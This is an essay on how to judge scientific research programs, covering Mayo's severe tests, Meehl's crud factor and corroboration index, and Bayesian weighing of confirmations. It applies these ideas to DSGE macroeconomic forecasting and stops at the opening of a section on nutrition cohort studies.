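Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that a result supports a claim only if the test was **severe**, meaning that the claim would probably have failed it if false. Novel predictions often meet this requirement, since there is little reason to expect the predicted result if the theory is false. But a claim can pass a severe test without being novel. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher calculates the average test score of a class and claims that this number is the class average. The scores support the claim about as well as any data could, even though the teacher used them to construct it, because a wrong average would not have matched them.

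The same source describes a study that failed Mayo's requirement. The study compared many infant experiences, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found a number of high correlations. A search this broad is likely to find correlations even if none of the relationships is real. If it covered 100 independent pairs, about five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the chance of at least one passing would be over 99%.

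Severity also helps to tell a good excuse from a bad one. During the solar eclipse of 1919, expeditions to Brazil and the island of Príncipe tested Einstein's prediction that the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight by up to 1.75 arcseconds. Both expeditions produced results that supported him, but the one in Brazil also produced a result that did not. The astronomers discarded it because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends this decision, although it resembles the rescues Popper condemned, because the astronomers had evidence that the result was unreliable and that claim had itself passed a severe test. Robert Hudson has argued that there were legitimate grounds to question that claim. Mayo replied that the result was still suspect enough to discard.

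The hard part is estimating how a false claim would have done, because a claim can be false in many ways and would pass more easily in some than in others. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober also complained that Mayo defines severity differently for the class average and the infant study, although she insists that both definitions express the same idea. A reviewer can avoid much of the difficulty in estimating by naming a specific alternative, such as "these variables are related for reasons that have nothing to do with the theory", and asking how often the test would succeed if that were true.

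### What a failed prediction refutes

Meehl had studied both Popper and Lakatos, and he wanted psychologists to see exactly what they were testing. Lakatos had lumped the auxiliary assumptions together in a protective belt. Meehl (2003), in *Causal and inferential relations between substantive theory, statistical hypothesis, and observational data*, separated them in a formula:

(T and Aₜ and Aᵢ and Cₚ and Cₙ) → (if O₁, then O₂)

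- T is the theory of interest.
- Aₜ stands for other theories that the investigator relies on.
- Aᵢ stands for assumptions about the instruments.
- Cₚ is the assumption that other things are equal.
- Cₙ is the statement that the investigator set up the experiment as described.
- O₁ and O₂ are observations.

If O₁ occurs without O₂, at least one of the five items on the left is false, and nothing in the result shows which.

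*Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) describes an invented experiment in which a prediction could fail for many reasons other than a false theory. A psychologist has a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company when they are under stress. To cause stress, the psychologist falsely tells some students that they failed an exam, then measures their need for company from stories they make up. If the predicted difference doesn't appear, the theory may be wrong, but the stories may also be a poor measure of the need for company. Good students may not believe the grade, or may get angry instead of anxious, and weak students may be used to failing. The research assistant may also have revealed the deception.

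Meehl thought that in personality and social psychology the auxiliary theories were often about as doubtful as the theory under test. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four auxiliary items independently has an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is then 41%, so a true theory would fail more often than it passed if the prediction was precise enough to need all four.

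### The crud factor

Meehl is better known for arguing that successful predictions can provide almost no support for a theory, because in the social sciences, and arguably in biology, everything correlates to some extent with everything else. He called this the **crud factor**. He and David Lykken had seen it in a 1966 questionnaire completed by 57,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota. They compared 15 items, such as the father's occupation, the number of siblings, religion, and whether the student liked school. All 105 pairs of items had statistically significant relationships, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce relationships as strong. When they split the items more finely, to make 990 pairs, 92% were significant. Even the branch of the Lutheran church that students belonged to was related to whether they played an instrument or sang.

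These relationships are real, and more data will not make them go away. Chance alone produces a different pattern. *Everything Is Correlated*, an anthology of writings on the subject, includes a simulation of 1,000 unrelated variables with 1,000 observations of each, in which only about 0.2% of the pairs show a correlation stronger than 0.1. In real data, the correlations come from a complicated mix of shared causes that nobody has fully worked out.

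Meehl calculated how often a worthless theory would succeed. In his example, psychologists draw a theory at random from one pot and two variables from another, then pretend that the theory predicts a positive correlation between the variables. The average correlation in their field is 0.30, and they divide their subjects into high and low halves on one of the variables.

1. The two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations on that variable.
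2. They therefore differ by about 0.30 × 1.6 = 0.48 standard deviations on the other variable.
3. With 37 people in each half, which Meehl found typical after leafing through some journals, a difference of this size is statistically significant about 64% of the time.
4. The direction was a guess, and it is right half the time.

The worthless theory therefore succeeds in about 32% of studies, though readers who see a 5% significance level may expect it to succeed in one in twenty.

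When a theory predicts only the direction of an effect, larger studies make a successful prediction weaker evidence for it. *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (Meehl, 1967) points out that better data make such tests in psychology easier to pass, and the success rate of a worthless theory rises toward one half. Physicists usually predict a number, so better measurements make their tests harder to pass.

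Meehl exempted pure experiments from this argument, meaning those that do not study the traits participants bring with them. He also accepted significance tests for practical questions, such as whether one fertilizer works better than another. But the problem extends beyond psychology. *The Crud Factor* finds it in recordings of brain activity, where larger samples only make the estimates of the background correlations more precise. If a real signal is about as strong as this background, no statistical threshold can reliably separate the two. The same is likely in any complex system that researchers can observe but not control, because its parts affect one another in so many ways.

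### When a theory has earned a defense

Meehl also argued that scientists are right to protect a theory from a failed prediction only if the theory already has "money in the bank". By this he meant successful predictions that would have been "damn strange coincidences" if the theory had nothing to do with the facts. Near misses also count for something if the prediction was precise enough.

The defense itself must not be ad hoc. Zahar distinguished three ways in which a change to a theory can be ad hoc: it leads to no new predictions, none of its new predictions has come true so far, or it clashes with the program's general approach. Meehl warned about changes to the "other things being equal" clause. If a prediction holds in most groups but fails in one, and the researchers blame some special factor in that group, they have to explain why the same factor does not change their results elsewhere.

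Meehl's rule is stricter with new programs than Lakatos was. Lakatos was willing to wait decades for a program's first success, but under Meehl's rule a program without one has no record to justify explaining away its failed predictions. Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it helps here, because a funder can pay for such a program without accepting elaborate explanations of why its first predictions failed.

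Meehl also wrote that when nobody enforces such a rule, psychologists tend to greet a theory with enthusiasm, test it many times with mixed results, and then amend it and keep adding ad hoc hypotheses. Eventually they lose interest and move on without having shown that the theory was false.

### Scoring a single prediction

To put numbers on a theory's record, Meehl proposed a corroboration index, which Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, explains in detail. It depends on how close the result came to the prediction and on how much the theory ruled out. Meehl measured both against what he called the *Spielraum*, the range of values that seemed possible before the test:

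- Closeness = 1 − (distance of the result from the predicted range ÷ Spielraum)
- Intolerance = 1 − (width of the predicted range ÷ Spielraum)
- Index = closeness × intolerance

A correlation can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, which makes the Spielraum 2. The scores below are illustrative.

| Predicted correlation | Result | Closeness | Intolerance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
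| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

A prediction of the sign alone can't score above 0.5, because it allows half of all possible values. The narrow prediction scores 0.86 even when it misses slightly. A significance test would count the sign prediction as a success and the narrow one, read strictly, as a failure, which Meehl thought was backwards.

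The last row shows a weakness in the index. A theory that predicted a small positive correlation and got a large negative one still outscores a theory that got the sign right. This happens because the Spielraum, the range of plausible results, includes correlations near −1 and 1, which few people who study a complex system expect. Such a wide range makes every miss look small. If the range is only −0.5 to 0.5, the score in the last row falls to 0.32. Reviewers who use the index should fix the range before they see the result, preferably from earlier findings of the same kind.

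The index also doesn't compare a theory with its rivals. Someone who predicts tomorrow's temperature to within a degree gets a high score, even if guessing today's temperature again would have been just as accurate.

Meehl averaged the scores from a series of tests and reported the average along with the number of tests. Ten correct predictions of sign have the same average as one, 0.5, so the average alone can't show how much the other nine should add.

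### Adding up confirmations

Bayes's rule, which Meehl put on the blackboard for his 2003 lecture, gives a way to add them up. It can be written like this:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the theory is true ÷ chance if it is false)

As an illustration, suppose a theory starts with a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9.

In a weak test, the theory predicts only the direction of an effect, and there are enough data to make every effect significant. A worthless theory then passes 50% of the time. A true theory passes about 70% of the time if its auxiliary assumptions all hold in 40% of tests and it does no better than a guess in the rest. Each success therefore multiplies the odds that the theory is true rather than worthless by 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4.

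In a risky test, the theory predicts a value within a narrow range. If a worthless theory would pass 1% of the time and a true one 40% of the time, a success multiplies the odds that the theory is true rather than worthless by 40.

| Record | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| One weak success | 1.4 | 13% |
| Ten independent weak successes | 29 | 76% |
| Seven weak successes and three failures | 2.3 | 20% |
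| One risky success | 40 | 82% |
| One risky failure | 0.61 | 6% |

Ten weak successes in a row count for less than one risky success. On average, a true theory would pass seven weak tests out of ten, which would barely support it, and its chance of passing all ten is under 3%. If every study of this kind in a literature succeeded, the most likely explanation is that some failures were not published.

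Failing the risky test counts fairly little against the theory, because even a true theory fails it most of the time. This fits Mayo's argument on her website, in *Heads I win, tails you lose* (2015), that Meehl and many followers of Popper are wrong to think a result can support a claim only if the opposite result would have refuted it.

*Nudging aside Meehl's paradox* (Leventhal, 1994) disputes Meehl's low opinion of weak tests. It blames the problem on directional predictions rather than significance tests, and defends a solution called multiple corroboration, in which researchers confirm several predictions of the same theory. The example partly supports this, since ten weak successes count for almost as much as one risky success, but only if the weak successes are independent.

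Multiplying the ratios for several successes is a mistake when the successes are not independent. The right ratio for a second success is its probability *given the first one* if the theory is true, divided by the same probability if the theory is false. Suppose that ten teams analyze the same survey in much the same way. Once the first team has found a positive correlation, the others are nearly certain to find it too, whether or not the theory is true. If the first success multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 1.4, each later one multiplies them by about 1, so all ten together multiply them by little more than 1.4. Collecting new data helps less than one might expect if every team uses the same questionnaire. If one success makes the next 95% likely when the theory is true and 90% likely when it is false, the next success multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

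Before counting a program's confirmations, a reviewer should ask what they have in common, such as data, instruments, software or an auxiliary assumption. In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, Meehl wanted researchers to look for numerical agreement between very different kinds of observations, which are less likely to share a source of error.

### Baselines, placebo tests and known-answer tests

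Reviewers seldom know the probabilities used in these calculations, but researchers can estimate them by running their methods on cases where the claim is already known to be true or false. They can also check whether a success adds anything to what people could do without the program.

Comparing a program with a **baseline**, the simplest available method for the same task, means applying both methods to the same cases and scoring them the same way. For an economic forecast, the baseline might be a prediction that nothing will change. If the program's method does better, it adds something on that task, but the comparison doesn't show whether the reason is a better theory or just extra data or computing power. If it does worse, even its accurate predictions are no evidence that the theory helps with the task. The theory may still be true, since a simple rule can exploit a regularity without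 explaining it. Researchers tend to put more work into their own method than into the baseline, so it's better if someone else sets up the baseline.

In a **placebo test**, researchers run a method on a system that lacks the structure the method is meant to detect, such as a neural network with random weights, and see whether the method "finds" it anyway. The share of false finds estimates how often the method succeeds when the claim is false, which a reviewer needs to know to judge severity. Meehl's random theories were a hypothetical placebo test, and they "succeeded" a third of the time.

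A good placebo removes the claimed structure and keeps everything else. If it also removes the background correlations, the test is too easy to pass. For this reason, *The Crud Factor* gives two thresholds, the classical one, which doesn't allow for those correlations, and one that does. If a method fails a good placebo test, its findings are not evidence by themselves, although the structure may still exist. If it passes, researchers know that it doesn't produce false structure in that kind of data, but they don't yet know whether it describes real structure correctly.

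In a **known-answer test**, researchers run a method on a system they already understand, such as a computer chip, and check whether it correctly identifies how the system works. The share of correct answers estimates how often the method succeeds when there is something to find. A failure is serious, because there is little reason to trust a method on a brain or an economy if it cannot explain a machine that people designed. The method's defenders can reply that the machine is too unlike the system they study, but then they should name the difference that matters and test the method on another system without that difference. A success is less conclusive, because the systems that people understand completely are usually simpler than the ones they want to study, and researchers who know the answer may unintentionally steer the method toward it.

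The placebo test and the known-answer test are most useful together. If a tool reports a mechanism in 60 out of 100 systems that contain it and in 30 out of 100 that do not, a positive report only doubles the odds that the mechanism is there. With 3 false reports instead of 30, a positive report would multiply the odds by 20. The known-answer test alone cannot distinguish these cases, because it produces 60 correct reports in both.

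## Macroeconomics: scoring forecasts against simple baselines

Macroeconomics is a good field for these tests because macroeconomists publish their forecasts. Central banks, international organizations and private firms forecast inflation and growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, and government statisticians publish the outcomes a few months later. Macroeconomists also use their models to compare policies, such as by estimating what would happen if a central bank raised interest rates. A model could be bad at forecasting and still useful for comparing policies, so each use needs a separate evaluation.

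### Error ratios, real-time data and horizon

The usual summary of a forecaster's errors is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). To calculate it, square each error, average the squares and take the square root. The result is roughly the size of a typical error, with extra weight on large ones. It means little alone, because inflation is easier to forecast in a calm decade than in a turbulent one. Dividing by the RMSE of a simple baseline over the same period removes most of this problem:

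Error ratio = RMSE of the model ÷ RMSE of the baseline

A ratio below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. Economists often use two baselines. A *no-change* forecast, which they call a random walk, repeats the latest known figure. A *constant* forecast always gives the same number, such as a long-run average.

The choice between them can reverse the result. In this invented example, inflation was 2% in the year before the forecasts began.

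| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual inflation (%) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| Model | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.87 |
| No change | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1.32 |
| Constant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.71 |

The model's errors are 1, −1, 1 and 0, so its mean squared error is 0.75 and its RMSE is 0.87. It beats the no-change forecast, with an error ratio of 0.65, but does worse than the constant, with a ratio of 1.22.

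The no-change forecast does badly here because it carries each year's random deviation into the next year's forecast. If inflation varies independently around a steady average, a model that always predicts that average has an RMSE 1/√2, or about 0.71, times that of the no-change forecast. But the constant in the table has an unfair advantage too, since 3% is the average of the four years being forecast, which nobody could have known beforehand. A fair constant would be the average of earlier years.

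A fair test also needs *real-time data*, the figures that forecasters had when they made their forecasts. Statisticians later revise their estimates of GDP and prices, so a model run on the revised figures uses information that no forecaster had. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, reconstructed the data available on each date that staff at the US Federal Reserve completed a forecast. For the forecast completed on June 25, 1997, they gave their model the preliminary estimate of first-quarter GDP from May 30, because the final estimate did not come out until June 27.

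Real-time data do not remove all hindsight, because economists choose a model's features after seeing how the economy behaved. Edge and Gürkaynak point out that a test on the years a model was built to explain is not a true test on new data.

The last thing to specify is the *horizon*, or how far ahead the forecast is for. Late in a quarter, forecasters have already seen some of its monthly figures, so an estimate for that quarter (a "nowcast") is much easier to make than a forecast for next year. A single average over all horizons can hide that a forecaster is accurate only for the current quarter.

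### What each revision newly predicted

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Others turned this into a relation between unemployment and inflation, the **Phillips curve**, and many economists thought that a government could permanently keep unemployment lower by accepting higher inflation. If so, high inflation and high unemployment should not have lasted side by side, but they did in the 1970s, a combination known as stagflation.

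Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued in the late 1960s that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment was temporary. Extra spending raises output at first because firms and workers have set prices and wages expecting stable prices. Once they expect inflation, unemployment returns to its old level and the inflation remains. This prediction was novel in Lakatos's sense because it came before the event and contradicted the rival view. However, Friedman and Phelps predicted only a pattern, and the jump in oil prices in 1973 would have pushed up both inflation and unemployment anyway.

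Robert Lucas generalized the argument in 1976. People act on what they expect the government to do, so a relation estimated under one policy may break down when the policy changes. The **Lucas critique** implies that such relations will shift, but not which ones or by how much. It mattered mostly as a requirement that future models rest on things policy does not alter, such as tastes and the available technology.

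The models that economists built to meet this requirement are **dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models**. They follow the economy over time (dynamic), random shocks disturb it (stochastic), and all markets are in balance together (general equilibrium). Economists usually simplify the equations until they have this form:

z(t) = d + T · z(t−1) + H · e(t)

Here z(t) is the state of the economy in quarter t, e(t) is the set of shocks, and d, T and H are numbers that the economist calculates from assumptions about tastes, technology and policy. To study a new policy, the economist changes the policy assumption, keeps the others, and recalculates d, T and H. The main statistical rival, a vector autoregression (VAR), has a similar form, but the economist estimates its coefficients directly from past data and so cannot tell from the VAR which of them a new policy would change.

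One reasonable statement of the hard core is that households and firms make the best plans they can, that these plans fit together, and that random shocks cause the economy's ups and downs. Most of the rest of the program has changed since its first version, the "real business cycle" model that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published in 1982. In that model, recessions were an efficient response to bad news about technology, and money had no effect on output. These bold claims did badly. *On DSGE Models* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt, 2018), which defends the wider program, lists several failures. The early models could not explain how much working hours vary, or why wages move so little with them. They also conflicted with the usual view that tight monetary policy caused the early 1980s recession in the United States.

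The next generation of models, called New Keynesian, added prices and wages that adjust slowly, so that monetary policy affects output for a while. Economists made other additions after comparing the model with data. After an unexpected cut in interest rates, consumption rises gradually and then falls back, whereas in a standard model it jumps at once. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Charles Evans therefore assumed in a 2005 model that habit makes people slow to change their spending. For the same reason, they assumed that changing the rate of investment is costly.

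By Worrall's test, the gradual rise gives these assumptions only conditional support, because the economists chose them to produce it. Christiano and colleagues cite work in finance and psychology as independent evidence for habits, but they concede that the standard assumption about prices, that each firm has a fixed chance of changing its price in any period, conflicts with some data on individual firms.

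Frank Smets and Raf Wouters estimated a larger model of the same kind in 2003 and 2007, and reported that it forecast well compared with VARs. This was a new result, as economists had thought earlier DSGE models too simple for forecasting.

The models failed badly on the 2008 financial crisis, giving no sign of the growing danger. Christiano and colleagues accept this criticism but add that nearly all academics and regulators missed the danger too. Some models already included obstacles to borrowing and lending ("financial frictions"), but these had little effect. After 2008, modelers added runs on lightly regulated lenders, changes in the riskiness of firms, and central banks' inability to cut interest rates much below zero.

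Most of this explained the crisis after the event, but financial frictions also implied that the recovery would be slow. *DSGE Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (Cai, Del Negro, Giannoni and colleagues, 2018) compared the forecasts of the New York Fed's DSGE model with others from the period. The model was about as accurate as private forecasters, and for output growth it was notably better than the median forecast of the Fed's own policy committee. The older Smets–Wouters model, which has no financial sector, did much worse when tested in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (McDonald and Shalizi, 2022). Ten years after the recession, it was still predicting a stronger recovery than the one that occurred. The slow recovery is probably the program's best novel prediction, though several of the people who reported it worked at the New York Fed.

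Another new prediction of standard DSGE models failed. With interest rates near zero, central banks promised to keep them low for longer than usual. The models implied that such promises would have implausibly large effects, a problem economists call the forward guidance puzzle.

One response was to add household inequality to the models. Earlier models had a single "representative" household that could borrow freely and moved its spending forward when interest rates fell. Household data suggest that this shift in spending matters little, partly because many people cannot borrow more. In a 2018 model by Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante, only a small group of households responds directly to a rate cut. Most of the effect comes later, as other households and firms respond to the change in demand.

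The modelers started from household data, so fitting those data again earns them little credit. But their models also make new predictions about which households change their spending after a rate cut, when, and by how much, and economists can check these against records that nobody used to build the models. Whether the newer models revise the research program or abandon it depends on what belongs to its core. McDonald and Shalizi count representative agents among the defining features of DSGE models, and on that reading the newer models have abandoned part of the core.

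### How DSGE forecasts compare with simple ones

Edge and Gürkaynak tested the Smets–Wouters model on forecasts made from 1992 to 2004 for periods up to 2006. They re-estimated the model at each forecast date with the data then available. They compared its forecasts with those of a VAR and of the Fed staff, who draw on judgment and far more information.

Judged by error ratios, the DSGE model forecast inflation and growth better than both rivals at nearly every horizon, although the staff forecast inflation better in the very short run. Edge and Gürkaynak then asked how much of the actual variation in inflation each set of forecasts explained.

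| Share of variation in inflation explained | Current quarter | Next quarter | Three quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE model | 13% | 0% | 2% |
| VAR | 17% | 3% | 4% |
| Fed staff | 48% | 8% | 2% |

All three were close to useless beyond the current quarter. The DSGE model explained less than 10% of the variation in growth at any horizon. Its typical error for inflation six quarters ahead was about 0.9 percentage points at an annual rate, which gives a 95% range 3.6 points wide. A forecast of between 0.2% and 3.8% is of little use to a central bank with a 2% target.

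The DSGE model usually beat the no-change forecast, but a constant forecast did about as well as the model and often better. The constant was the actual average over the test period, which no forecaster could have known in advance, and for growth the difference in accuracy between the constant and the model was not statistically significant. Still, inflation in these years behaved much like random variation around a steady average, and the √2 calculation shows that the no-change forecast is easy to beat under those conditions.

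Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian had earlier found that a no-change rule for inflation beat both the Fed staff and Phillips-curve models from 1984 to 1999. The DSGE model's win over a no-change rule suggests progress by comparison, but the two tests cover different years, and Edge and Gürkaynak's rule repeated the figure for a single quarter, which makes it easy to beat when quarterly inflation is noisy.

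Later results are no better. When Edge and Gürkaynak extended the comparison to 2010, the DSGE model, the VAR and private forecasters all missed the start of the recession and then its severity. The private forecasters adjusted faster during each quarter because they could read the news. *The NY Fed DSGE model* (Del Negro, Dogra and colleagues, 2023) reports that the New York Fed's model was about as accurate as private forecasters from 2011 until the Covid pandemic, but somewhat worse afterwards.

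The surge in inflation after the pandemic led the Bank of England to ask Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, for an independent review. The resulting report, *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication* (2024), makes 12 recommendations about how the Bank produces forecasts, uses them in its decisions and explains them to the public. These are sensible things to review, but better procedures do not show whether the forecasts beat a baseline.

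Coroneo (2026), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, found that the Bank's inflation forecasts had large errors in recent years but were still accurate relative to common benchmarks. This relative accuracy is a better guide to the forecasters' skill than the size of the errors, which newspapers report, because the same shocks also made the benchmarks less accurate. Coroneo also stresses that central bank forecasts are conditional on an assumed path for things such as interest rates. If the assumption turns out wrong, the forecast can miss even though the economics behind it was right, so a reviewer should record the assumptions along with the forecasts.

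Some researchers now use DSGE models to help train statistical forecasters. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) supplements the 312 quarters of real US data with artificial data from the Smets–Wouters model, much as physical weather models are used to produce training data. This suggests another test of the theory. If the theory describes the economy, its artificial data should improve forecasts more than artificial data from a plain VAR.

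### Recessions forecast in advance

A government may care less about average errors in calm years than about a warning of the next recession. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), An, Jalles and Loungani studied forecasts of annual growth for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They found 153 recessions, defined as years in which output fell. In April of the year before a recession, the average private forecast was for falling output in only 5 cases. By October of the recession year, the number had risen to 118.

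At the earlier date, forecasters wrongly predicted a recession in only 8 of the 1,153 cases without one. Overall, they were right about whether output would fall in 1,150 of 1,306 cases, slightly fewer than the 1,153 they would have got right by always predicting no recession.

The forecasts still contained some information. Forecasters very rarely predicted recessions, but they did so before 3.3% of actual recessions and 0.7% of other years, so a prediction of recession multiplied the odds of one by nearly five. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of recession may also reasonably forecast positive growth, if that is the average of the possible outcomes. This is a good reason for forecasters to publish probabilities, which reviewers could then check.

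Forecasts from the International Monetary Fund were almost the same as private ones, and both also missed strong booms. An and colleagues suggest several causes, including late data and models that cannot generate large swings. They also suggest that a false alarm may hurt a forecaster's reputation more than missing a recession that everyone else missed. The study covers forecasters of all kinds, so it counts against the field's ability to predict recessions, not against DSGE models in particular.

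### A placebo test with mislabeled data

McDonald and Shalizi tested whether the Smets–Wouters model describes anything about the economy or merely fits smooth lines to numbers. The model uses seven series: output, consumption, investment, wages, hours worked, inflation and the interest rate. As a placebo test, McDonald and Shalizi swapped the series' labels, for instance by entering hours worked as investment. This removes the data's economic meaning but leaves the numbers unchanged.

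Seven names can be assigned to seven data series in 5,040 ways, only one of which is correct. For each assignment, the model was estimated on 200 quarters of US data, beginning in 1956, and used to forecast the remaining 51, up to the end of 2018. The result depended on how the forecasts were scored.

| Measure | Wrong labelings that beat the right one |
|---|---|
| Forecast error relative to the correctly labeled model, averaged over the series | 38% |
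| Forecast error relative to each series' own variance | 51% |
| Probability the model gave to the new data | 8% |
| Fit to the data used for estimation, allowing for prior assumptions | 0% |

If the labels made no difference, about half the wrong labelings should beat the right one, and on the second measure almost exactly half did. The correctly labeled model scored 1.39, and the best mislabeled version scored 0.53 (lower is better). Always predicting the series' average would score roughly 1.

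McDonald and Shalizi conclude that there are strong reasons to doubt that the model captures anything important about the economy's structure. But on their third measure, only 8% of wrong labelings did better than the correct one, so correct labels seem to help the model estimate how likely various outcomes are, even though they don't improve its central forecasts much. The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence, since Smets and Wouters designed the model and its prior assumptions for correctly labeled data. All the comparisons also rely on the same 51 quarters, which include one very unusual recession. Repeating the test on other countries and periods would show how much the results depend on that sample.

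They also used the model to generate artificial economic histories, then tried to recover the values they had put in. Even with 275 years of data, some of the estimates settled on wrong values. The estimate of how strongly people's work responds to wages, for example, was about 93% too low. This is worrying for policy analysis, which depends on such values. One weakness of the work is that their estimates from real data differed from those of Smets and Wouters, sometimes dramatically, and they could not explain why. An independent team should therefore repeat the work before anyone relies on the exact figures.

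### Whether a poor forecaster can still compare policies

Defenders of DSGE models say that forecasting was never their main purpose. Christiano and colleagues point out that nobody can run randomized trials on whole economies. Past episodes help, but no two are alike, and a VAR can't show what would change under a policy that nobody has tried. A central bank still has to choose a policy, so it needs some model of how the parts of the economy interact. With a DSGE model, critics can at least see the assumptions and challenge them.

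Edge and Gürkaynak add that a well-run economy should be hard to forecast. If a central bank expects inflation to rise, it raises interest rates until it no longer expects this. If it does this well, the only changes left in inflation are ones it did not foresee. Even a correct model would then forecast badly, and so would its rivals, as they did.

Reviewers can test this explanation, which could otherwise become an all-purpose excuse, because it implies that forecasts should be better in periods when policy let inflation swing widely. Edge and Gürkaynak cite a study by Christina Romer and David Romer, who found that the Fed staff forecast inflation very well in an earlier period of large swings. That supports the explanation, but not DSGE models in particular. Edge and Gürkaynak admit that a plainly wrong model, in which inflation is a constant plus random noise, would also imply that nobody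 can forecast it. The explanation also does little to explain poor forecasts of 2008 or of the inflation after Covid, since the economy was not under close control in either case.

McDonald and Shalizi reply that a model with the right causal structure should also forecast well. This is true only up to a point, because large random shocks limit any model's accuracy. But a DSGE model implies how large its errors should be. An economist can simulate the model, forecast the simulated data, and compare those errors with the model's errors on real data. If the errors on real data are much larger, the model's poor forecasts can't be excused on the grounds that it is good for policy.

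In *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*, the economist Paul Romer (2016) attacked the models' use for policy and argued that the field had gone backwards for more than three decades. His main evidence is the period after August 1979, when Paul Volcker became chair of the Federal Reserve. The Fed raised real interest rates (rates minus inflation) from about zero to about 5%. In the two recessions that followed, unemployment rose from 6.3% to 7.8% and then from 7.2% to 10.8%, and inflation fell sharply. Fed officials had said in internal discussions that the new policy would raise rates and dampen inflation. Yet Smets and Wouters, using data that include these years, concluded that monetary policy shocks explain only a small part of the variation in output and inflation. In their model, most of the variation comes from shocks that nobody can observe directly, which Romer mocked as trolls and gremlins.

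Romer is partly unfair. A monetary policy shock in the Smets–Wouters model is a departure from the central bank's usual way of responding to the economy. These departures could be small even if the usual response matters a great deal, and the model does allow monetary policy to affect output. Romer's complaint about flexibility is harder to answer. When critics objected that the model's shocks to wages and prices were implausibly large, later work reduced them by adding shocks to household preferences. Unless the new shock predicts something else, this is the kind of revision that Lakatos counted as degenerating. Romer also argued that the available data are not enough to determine so many unknowns, so the results depend heavily on the economist's starting assumptions. The known-answer test also suggests this. Christiano and colleagues agree that economists cannot choose between many of the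 models using macroeconomic data alone, but say they can by using data on individual households and firms.

Christiano and colleagues also describe central banks' use of DSGE models as a market test. Their use shows that the models are convenient and perhaps persuasive, but not that they forecast well, since governments relied on the Phillips curve too.

A better test would look at the effects of policies. This is difficult because nobody observes the same economy both with and without a policy, and because the test needs many cases. Suppose a model predicts that a rate cut will raise output by 0.3%, and forecasts of output typically miss by 1%. To detect the effect at twice its standard error, an economist would need (2 × 1 ÷ 0.3)², or about 45, independent rate cuts. A single episode, such as Volcker's disinflation, would be enough only if the effect were very large.

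Economists therefore pool many small surprises. One method measures how interest-rate markets move in a short window around a central bank's announcement, when little else is likely to have moved them. Its results broadly match those of older methods based on VARs. In both, a surprise rate cut raises output for a time and raises inflation a little. Christiano and colleagues tried 700 combinations of VAR details and starting dates, and report that the basic pattern mostly held.

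This evidence is enough to reject the original real business cycle model, which implied no effect on output. It supports later DSGE models less than it seems to, because modelers often choose a model's parameters to match these same responses. To test those models, economists could record their predictions before a policy change, including its effects on groups the model distinguishes, such as households with and without savings. They could then check whether those predictions were more accurate than those of a rival model and of a simple rule based on past rate changes. Predictions for different households are especially useful because one policy change then yields many comparisons, although these are not fully independent.

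### Verdicts for prediction and for policy analysis

If the purpose is prediction, DSGE modeling is not clearly a progressing program. The models came to match professional forecasters, which was an achievement because they had seemed too simple to forecast at all, but in calm years those forecasters were only about as accurate as a constant forecast. The models' novel prediction of a slow recovery after 2008 was confirmed, which keeps the program from looking degenerate. But one such success in a decade is weak evidence of progress, and the New York Fed model's relative accuracy fell after Covid. A funder who only wants better forecasts has no strong reason to prefer these models to cheaper statistical ones.

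For policy analysis, the evidence supports the direction of some effects, especially that unexpectedly tight money reduces output for a while. Friedman held that view before DSGE models existed, so little of the credit for it belongs to the DSGE program. The program's own contribution should be estimating the size of effects and analyzing new policies, but its record on these is poor or untested. Forward guidance was a new policy, and the standard models' predictions about it were badly wrong. Models with unequal households are the most promising revision because they produce detailed predictions that could fail, but the evidence does not yet justify the confidence a central bank might be tempted to place in them.

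## Nutrition research: checking whether findings hold and add up

Nutrition researchers seldom publish dated forecasts that anyone can score, as macroeconomists do. They typically report that people who eat more of something have higher or lower rates of a disease. Reviewers can check such claims by asking whether they hold up under a stronger test than the one that produced them, and whether later researchers can build on them. Building on a finding means more than citing it, because the later work must depend on the finding being true. For example, physicists rely on earlier findings about electrons when they use electron beams to study something else.

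Most of the dispute about nutrition research concerns chronic disease. One reasonable statement of the hard core is that what people eat over many years strongly affects their risk of heart disease, cancer and early death, and that researchers can detect these effects by asking people about their diets. The purpose is intervention, since researchers hope to tell people what to eat. The stronger test is therefore a randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose who changes their diet, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else.

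### How observational diet studies work

Most of the evidence comes from cohort studies, which have four steps:

1. Recruit a large number of people, most of them healthy.
2. Ask them what they usually eat, often with a long questionnaire.
3. Follow them for years and record who falls ill or dies.
4. Compare people who eat a lot of some food with people who eat little of it, after adjusting for differences such as age and smoking.

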